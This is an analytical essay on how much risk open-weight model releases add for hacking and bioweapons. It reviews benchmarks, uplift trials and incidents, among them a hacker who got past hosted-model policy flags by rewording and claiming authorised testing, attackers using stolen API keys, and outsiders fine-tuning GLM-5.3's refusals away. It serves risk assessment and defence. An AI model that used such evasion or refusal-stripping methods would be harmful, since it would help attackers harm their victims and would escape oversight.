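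AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, which makes V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper. On these tasks the open-weight model gives an attacker no new ability, but it lets a criminal who wants to run thousands of simple attacks run more of them for the same money. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

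*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic case. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. The researchers, from Epoch AI, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model used the upcoming fixes to identify flaws that were still open, and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

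Before this, an attacker needed a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model, to do the same. But the $1,000 leaves out most of the more than $100,000 the researchers spent on the Firefox work, which included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They had set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and few such hackers could spend that much. The team spent another, similar amount on Google Chrome and never broke in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

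None of the providers that Ament and colleagues used blocked them, including Z.ai's own service. They had presented the task as a security exercise, but their activity otherwise looked just like a real attack. This is evidence against assuming that every hosted model is supervised. An attacker could have done all this on Z.ai's service without downloading anything. The public weights would matter if Z.ai started to monitor its customers properly, because the attacker could then carry on with another provider or a private copy.

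### Where the two frontiers stand in December 2026

Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed models, led by Claude Fable 5.2, in general ability. The gap looks wider in hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

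Anthropic's finding implies a shorter gap, because GLM-5.3 was released in August, only about four months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. The choice of tests and the date of measurement may each explain part of the difference, since an open-weight model falls further behind every month that closed models improve and no better open one appears. K3.1 Pro may already have narrowed the gap again. Ament and colleagues point to early results suggesting that it is better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, although those results come from Moonshot, its developer.

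For a company deciding whether to release the weights of a model at the closed frontier, a gap of three to seven months is a rough estimate of how long the world would otherwise wait for an open equivalent. Most developers of open-weight models are not in that position. They compete with each other, so the relevant wait is the time until the next open model of equal strength.

The wait for a stronger open-weight model has recently been very short. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model when it came out on 16 June. Moonshot published the stronger K3 in late July, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 in August. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private and everything else had stayed the same, attackers would have waited about a month for something better. It is doubtful that everything else would have stayed the same, since developers respond to each other's releases. Still, with releases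 this close together, it is hard to blame any one of them for a lasting change in what attackers could do.

### Biology: help compared with what?

Hacking benchmarks run entirely on computers, so testers can see whether an attack works. In biology, a model's good answers to questions don't show that a person could do the laboratory work with its help. Researchers test this with uplift trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how well the two groups do. The group without AI is the baseline, and what the trial can show depends on what that group is allowed to use.

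*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) completed the core tasks with AI, and about five (6.6%) did so without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The trial is still evidence against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, though newer models may be more helpful.

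*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI helped much more with work done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI answered 4.16 times as accurately as novices with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The two results are compatible if AI is good at supplying knowledge but less good at teaching someone to handle cells and liquids. An attacker needs both the knowledge and the manual skill, so the laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger, even though it recorded few successes.

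Both trials used the internet as their baseline, so they measure what AI adds to search engines and published papers. Neither had a group that used an existing hosted model with its safeguards on, which is the comparison needed to judge the effect of one more open-weight release. In the computer-based trial, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If that is typical, hosted models already provide much of the measured help, and an open-weight model of the same ability would add less than the measured factor of four. It would add more if hosted models had stronger safeguards.

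CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show the difference in access more directly. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct or test whether novices could use them. The results are evidence that GLM-5.2 withholds less than the US models, but they do not show that it has helped anyone make a weapon.

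### One model, three baselines

GLM-5.3 can look harmless or alarming depending on what it is compared with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's ExploitBench figures for several models, so the models can be compared on one scale.

| Baseline in August 2026 | Result of the comparison | What GLM-5.3 seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model (Mythos 5, 78.0%) | GLM-5.3 is 23.6 points lower | No new ability, but use without oversight |
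| Best earlier open-weight model (Kimi K3, 32.2%) | GLM-5.3 is 22.2 points higher | A large advance for anyone limited to open models |
| No AI | No common score | Browser exploits for about $1,000 each, once the set-up exists |

Which row applies depends on the attacker. A government with its own advanced models, or a group that can reliably get past the safeguards of the best hosted models, gained little from GLM-5.3 except perhaps a lower price. Before GLM-5.3, a criminal stopped by those safeguards had only Kimi K3 and weaker models, so the second row applies. The last row shows how much AI as a whole has changed hacking, so it overstates what GLM-5.3 added.

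How much danger a release adds depends on its date as much as on the attacker. Suppose another developer publishes a model in December that matches GLM-5.3's score of 54.4%, without describing its safety training. Attackers would already have GLM-5.3 or a better open-weight model, so the new one would add nothing on this measure. It could still add risk if it ran on much cheaper hardware, needed less preparation, or were better at something other than hacking. Otherwise, publishing its weights would change little for attackers, and most of any added danger could come from the missing safety details.

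## Whether attackers turn to open models

An open-weight model adds harm only if someone does more damage with it than they would have done without it. Attackers who can already use a stronger hosted model may have no reason to switch. Some will do better with the weaker open model, though, because the provider of a hosted model can see what they are doing and may cut them off, while nobody can monitor a private copy.

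### A choice between two models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hosted model would give a criminal a 30% chance of breaking into a company if the provider left the account alone, but the provider has a 60% chance of closing the account first. The criminal's overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. An open-weight model that succeeds 20% of the time is weaker but still the better choice for the criminal. Publishing it raises the criminal's chance of success by 8 percentage points rather than 20, because the hosted model already offered 12%.

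The criminal would stay with the hosted model if the provider cut off fewer than a third of such users. Bans also do little to push people towards open models if they can sign up again. If the criminal can open a second account, the chance of success with the hosted model rises to 19.2%, and a third account raises it to 23.5%.

Attackers may also worry that the provider's logs will identify them later. Suppose a criminal would gain $100,000 from a successful attack, and would have a 30% chance of success with the hosted model and 20% with the open one. If the provider cuts off 10% of users, the expected gain from using the hosted model is $27,000. If the logs also have a 10% chance of exposing the criminal, and exposure would cost $300,000, the expected loss from exposure is $30,000. The criminal would then lose $3,000 on average by using the hosted model but gain $20,000 by using the open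 one, and so attacks only if the open model is released.

| The criminal's situation | Without the new open model | With it | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider cuts off 60% of users | Hosted model, 12% | Open model, 20% | +8 points |
| The same, but an older open model succeeds 15% of the time | Older open model, 15% | New open model, 20% | +5 points |
| Provider cuts off 10%, and exposure costs nothing | Hosted model, 27% | Hosted model, 27% | None |
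| Provider cuts off 10%, and exposure costs $100,000 | Hosted model, 27% | Open model, 20% | −7 points |
| Provider cuts off 10%, and exposure costs $300,000 | No attack | Open model, 20% | +20 points |

In the fourth row, the criminal accepts a lower chance of success in exchange for privacy, but investigators also lose the logs. The number of attackers who switch is therefore a poor measure of added harm. The largest increase in harm comes from people whom monitoring had deterred from attacking at all, and they are the hardest to count.

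### Saxe's argument: monitoring kept attackers away

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that many attackers were in this last position until June 2026. To use the best models, they had to keep replacing fake accounts and find wordings the models would accept. Even then, the providers logged everything, so a later investigation could reveal the attackers' methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit their use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running software themselves.

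In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2 removed the risk. It was the first open-weight model that people widely accepted as good at such long tasks, anyone could fine-tune it to agree to any request, and it would run on eight high-end graphics processors "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe also predicted an underground market in which criminals sell access to models like this, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, so their customers would not need their own hardware.

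The argument is plausible, but Saxe gives no estimate of how many attackers monitoring had deterred, and it failed to deter some. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both hosted models. He had little skill and often gave only vague instructions. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on.

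Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

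Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They stole an API key, a code that lets software use a hosted model through the key owner's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack more organisations. In another break-in, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic stopped the activity in every case it describes, but a ban weeks after the theft doesn't lower the attacker's chance of success. A stolen key also makes the logs less useful for identifying the thief, since the account belongs to a victim.

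These cases suggest that providers often failed to cut attackers off in time, which puts many attackers in the third row of the table. They don't refute Saxe, because Anthropic has no logs of people who stayed away. Anthropic also chose the most notable of the cases it caught. Monitoring may be getting better. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. An attacker who is blocked from using those models has more reason to consider an open one.

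### Hardware and tools

A reader who commented on Saxe's post was surprised that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models as widely as Claude, and suspected that the large models were too hard to run. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had made a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview, saying that if somebody published the weights of a model that large, most people who downloaded them could not use them. For illustration, Lambert guessed at a size of 8 trillion weights, which would take about 100 of NVIDIA's H100 processors to run, at roughly $10,000 a day. A user would also need software that lets the model work on real tasks, as Claude Code does for Anthropic's models.

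At about $4 an hour each, the eight processors for GLM-5.2 would cost about $800 a day, or somewhat more because Saxe has a newer type in mind. An established ransomware gang could easily afford that. A beginner might not be able to, and would have to pay even while the processors sat idle. Users of hosted models pay only for what they use, so a private copy makes most sense for someone who runs it around the clock or shares the cost, as in the underground market that Saxe expects. Renting also leaves some trace, because the cloud company knows who is paying even if it never sees what the model writes.

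Smaller models lower the cost further. Uren thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. This is an expert's judgement rather than a test result. If Uren is right, Lambert's estimate applies to the most difficult attacks, such as building new browser exploits, and applies much less to routine break-ins at badly defended companies.

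A lack of tools is less of an obstacle for attackers than it was. Anthropic notes that anyone can download attack software such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of what a state-sponsored group used for its autonomous attacks in 2025. Attackers can connect such software to a model of their choice, though this still takes some skill. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who describes open models as cheaper for attackers but potentially harder to set up.

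A lack of hardware or tools wouldn't stop a government from using an open model. Yet in September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in a campaign against about thirty organisations. The group could presumably have paid for its own processors. It may have accepted Anthropic's monitoring because open models were still too weak for the job. If so, better open models would give such groups a reason to switch. They might also accept monitoring because they think the logs can't hurt them much, since a foreign court is unlikely to be able to punish them.

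### Which models attackers have used

The most direct evidence about how an attacker chooses a model comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It gained access to the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up several AI tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but ran autonomous attacks with DeepSeek. Unit 42 concludes that the safeguards on the Western services probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. OpenAI confirmed that it had refused some requests and disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign. The hacker also connected to DeepSeek directly, but sent traffic to the two Western tools through an intermediary, which made it harder to trace. This behaviour is what Saxe's argument would predict.

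The hacker gained little from DeepSeek. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model looked for servers running a program with a known flaw, found that the one vulnerable server lacked a setting the attack required, and chose a different program to attack. It then sampled about 100 of more than 25,000 Chinese systems and found three with vulnerable versions, but could not get past their login requirements. The hacker did, however, manually steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. There were signs that the hacker had used Codex on the exploits, so a closed model may have helped with the attacks that worked, though Unit 42 could not recover the logs.

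DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the hacker used the company's hosted service and would have had the same help if the weights had been private. As with the Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3, public weights would matter only if the provider monitored its customers more strictly.

Other attackers combine open and closed models. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a hacker whose agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The agents had tried more than 1,200 sites since 25 September, according to Forlini, and used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Claude Code. That is about $4 per site tried and $50 per company broken into. At that cost, such an attacker has little financial reason to rent processors for a private copy of an open model.

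The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is harder to classify. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered it, found that autonomous AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attack came from overseas and said that the agencies had "handled" it (*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, AsiaOne, 2026). Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this.

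TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack "fully open source", and the ministry named OpenClaw as an example of the agents involved. OpenClaw is software for directing a model, and users can connect it to a closed model as easily as to an open one. The use of open-source agents is therefore not evidence that the attackers used an open-weight model, let alone a private copy of one.

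| Attack | Models | Access | How investigators learned which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Claude | Hosted | Anthropic noticed suspicious activity |
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Hosted | Researchers received a copy of the hacker's files |
| Unit 42's Chinese-speaking hacker | Mainly DeepSeek | Hosted | The hacker's AI agent put the files online by accident |
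| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Apparently hosted | The hacker left the control software exposed |

None of these four attacks is known to have involved a private copy of an open-weight model. They show that attackers use models from open-weight developers, but not that publishing the weights made the attacks possible.

### Copies with the refusals removed

Attackers who want to use an open model privately can avoid the cost of fine-tuning it by downloading a copy that someone else has already altered. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026), summarising Anthropic's findings, reports that several developers released versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals within days. Anthropic's team made one at its first attempt, using about $4,400 of computing. On one standard set of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3%, with almost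 no loss of ability.

Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people changed the model, Axios reported. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects someone to strip the safeguards from each capable new release. Copies without safeguards are evidence that attackers could easily switch to open models, but not that they have. Security researchers and people who dislike refusals also download these copies, and download counts don't distinguish them from attackers.

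### What the lack of reported attacks can show

In early October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to download, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco summarized the post as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert added that most publicly known attacks involving AI had been attributed to closed models rather than open ones. Lambert also thought that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

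Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in what some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. The wave is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws. The break-ins at more than 100 companies also came to light that month, but the hacker had used DeepSeek and Claude Code, not GLM-5.3.

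Public reports are a poor guide to how often attackers use private copies of open models. A company that hosts a model has logs and may publish what it finds, but investigators can usually identify a privately run model only if the attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving a server exposed. For example, if attackers carried out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with private copies, and investigators identified the model in 40% of the first group and 5% of the second, the public would hear of 40 attacks with hosted models and five with private copies.

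*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. The reports name the model in only 119 of them. The database has 177 attacks for 2026, up from 80 in 2025. AI carried out some of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 the year before. AI-assisted hacking has probably increased, although more people are also looking for it, and these totals do not show how much open-weight models contributed.

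The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that GLM-5.3 enabled a serious attack in its first month. If investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model within that month only 10% of the time, the lack of reports lowers that belief to 47%. If they would trace it 80% of the time, the belief falls to 17%. Quiet data theft is closer to the 10% case, while an attack that shut down banks or hospitals is closer to the 80% case, and people would notice the shutdown even if nobody could name the model. Lambert's observation is therefore good evidence against the prediction that GLM-5.3 would quickly cripple essential systems, but weak evidence about ordinary crime.

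Attribution also takes time. Dream published its findings on the Taiwan attack about a month after it happened, and Anthropic's September report covers activity going back to the previous December. If investigators are equally slow with GLM-5.3, some attacks from its first month may not become public until the middle of 2027.

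## Which safety training still protects after release

Outsiders removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and more refusal training would probably not have stopped them. Once attackers can alter the weights, training that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model can last much longer than training that only stops the model from sharing it.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

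*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A small amount of further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper because the model doesn't need to relearn those abilities.

A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do, as OpenAI found when it tried to misuse gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. One of their biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. After the team removed the refusals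 and trained the model further on biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service could also weaken the model's refusals by accident. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made Qwen2.5 much less safe, while Llama 3 stayed about as safe as before on the same data. Removing the fifth of the examples that seemed most likely to cause this reduced the damage but did not always prevent it.

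Researchers have had little success adding safeguards after pretraining that withstand retraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work in *Deep Ignorance* and found that attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. The team tried filtering the pretraining data instead.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

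O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. This caught 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest version dropped everything it flagged. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones, which roughly halved the number dropped there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

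The team then tested the models with questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. These questions measure knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format where they could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

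To test whether the filtered models could relearn what they had missed, the team retrained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

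The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 an hour each. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack on a small model, which is more than refusal training can do. It doesn't show what would happen if a government or a rich criminal group spent a thousand times as much. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make undoing them too expensive for most attackers.

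### When the attacker supplies the facts

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

A technique called circuit breaking helped here. It trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing, and models trained this way did badly on the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning soon undid this protection, even when the fine-tuning was harmless. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better against several attacks, though no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

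O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if the facts are easy to find, because a person could look them up. This is true of a model that only repeats facts, but a more capable model could also explain a difficult paper, notice that two papers contradict each other and suggest what to try next. Agents can now search for the papers too. So filtering probably protects best where the missing knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many sources, and less well against someone who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

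### What the 2026 studies add

Newer experiments support the finding that filtering is hard to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at reconstructing the missing knowledge from the remaining data. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in Deep Ignorance, and the trend may not continue that far.

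A developer may be able to do more than filter dangerous text out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted their weights to make them worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. If retraining a filtered model cost an attacker $10,000, a twentyfold increase would raise that to $200,000, which would stop many criminals but few governments. Stronger suppression also makes a model worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

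O'Brien and colleagues had tried a method that sounds similar and got the opposite result. They trained the filtered models on documents containing false information about hazardous biology, which often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing. Small differences in method can evidently determine whether extra training against a subject helps or backfires.

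Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data can give lasting protection, but filtering out toxic language or a very narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering out a narrow topic probably fails because a model can rebuild it from neighbouring ones. Their paper shares several authors with Deep Ignorance, so the two do not independently support each other.

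Image models fit the pattern. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after a filter had removed every unsafe picture it found from their training data. Fine-tuning them on only safe pictures then raised the share of unsafe output by about nine percentage points. A model that can draw people and has learned what bodies look like needs to learn little more to draw a nude, whereas a language model can't work out the details of a virus from general knowledge of English.

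"Filtered for safety" can also describe filtering unrelated to weapons or hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, describes removing adult content and personal data during pretraining, and leaves filters for specific harms until later. The pretraining filtering may be worthwhile, but it gives no reason to expect the model to lack knowledge of dangerous biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of filtering a skill

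Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. This filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. The older K3 scored 33.3%, so the filtering undid only about a sixth of the newer model's improvement.

One explanation is that Moonshot intervened only after pretraining. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3.1 Pro therefore still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Deep Ignorance tested models that had not been pretrained on the dangerous material, so its results on retraining don't apply to K3.1 Pro.

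Hacking is also harder to separate from useful abilities than virology is. To exploit a flaw, a model must read and understand code, run tools and recover from mistakes, all skills that a good programming assistant needs. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, according to Constantin. Removing every hacking exercise from the training of a model that good at programming could not make it bad at finding bugs. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

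The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker could retrain it on hacking exercises, and the version without the cuts shows that such material can raise the score by at least nine points. Few attackers have Moonshot's staff and computing power, so most would recover less.

Attackers could also use a different model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. On this measure, the filtering left K3.1 Pro less capable than a model attackers could already get, so it reduced how much the release helped them, though it couldn't affect the capabilities they already had.

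Outside tests suggest the released model is still very good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. The institute did not have the unfiltered version for comparison, so the filtering may still have made a difference. But neither the filtering nor the refusal training prevented K3.1 Pro from becoming the strongest hacking model anyone can download.

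### How OpenAI tried to misuse its own model

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss-120b covered biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, left out a third danger OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than the one in Deep Ignorance. The team also used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers don't have.

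The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, although its biology training had included exercises in doing so.

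OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. The finding that gpt-oss was also below this level therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI was right about o3. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, and Wallace and colleagues accept that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do.

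The hacking results were less worrying. After the team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, it improved only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. It scored below o3 on every test, and without hints it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks. Refusals had not lowered its scores, since the original model never refused these tasks. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

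The test also gave a discouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had applied filters for hazardous knowledge and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. As a consolation, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing text back.

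This does not contradict Deep Ignorance. Halving the text on a subject leaves the other half to learn from, and a large model may need only a few good sources. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document that contained two terms from their list, including many harmless ones. A developer who wants the same protection probably has to lose many harmless documents too.

### The tests of Inkling

Few developers report a worst-case test. The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab did one for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test: in-house evaluations, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities, and attacks by four outside organisations.

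The outside testers covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's worst-case test. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. The company's own tests included harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

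Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance by being easy to customise.

OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss was dangerous and whether it was more dangerous than other open models. Thinking Machines mainly compared its Inkling models with other open models, because neither was among the most capable available. A model can be no more dangerous than the others and still be dangerous if they are. Thinking Machines treats filtering dangerous knowledge as a research question, not an established solution, and plans to open more capable models in stages.

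### What a worst-case test can miss

A worst-case test shows the most harmful capability the developer managed to get from the model, and attackers may get more. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents had only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. They also did not add back the biology documents that had been filtered out of the training data.

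The test was also biased in the opposite direction, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not the three open-weight models they compared it with. DeepSeek R1 might have improved as much with the same retraining, so the test probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the danger from open models.

The developer can't test for methods found after the release. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from poor use of time and tools, and better software around the model can fix some of these without changing the weights. A test from August 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with the same weights and the tools of 2027.

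How much later methods add to the danger of an old release depends on what else people can download by then. Someone who discovers a better method will usually apply it to the newest open-weight model, not one from two years earlier. Later methods add most to the danger if the old model is still the best one that runs on cheap hardware, or if newer models lack the relevant knowledge because developers filtered their training data. In the second case, careful filtering by one developer would achieve little while an older, unfiltered model of similar ability remained available.

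### Who benefits from careful training

If a model's safety training only teaches it to refuse requests, a determined misuser gains almost as much from a carefully trained model as from a carelessly trained one. Removing the refusals takes some effort, or the misuser can wait a short time for somebody else to post an altered copy. Good filtering of the training data can make a larger difference, but only in the subjects it covers.

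| Safety training | Ordinary user | Casual misuser | Determined and well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | The model declines most harmful requests | Blocked until an altered copy appears | Almost no obstacle |
| Thorough filtering of a whole field | The model also knows less about harmless parts of the field | Little to find, unless the user supplies the documents | Must pay for retraining or supply the documents |
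| Partial removal of a skill, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably little difference | Slightly less help | Slightly less help, some of it recoverable |

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, 200 groups gain enough from the model to cause 100 units of harm a year, defenders avert 60 and the missing safety details add 10, so the release adds 50. Suppose those figures describe a model with no refusals, and that refusals would stop ten groups that can't fine-tune the model and never find an altered copy. Attackers would then cause 95 units of harm, and the release would add 45. If filtering instead halved the help every group received, attackers would cause 50 units and the release would add nothing.

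This assumes that filtering doesn't make the model less useful to defenders, which is more plausible in biology than in hacking. If filtering also halved the amount of harm defenders averted, from 60 units to 30, the release would still add 30 units of harm.

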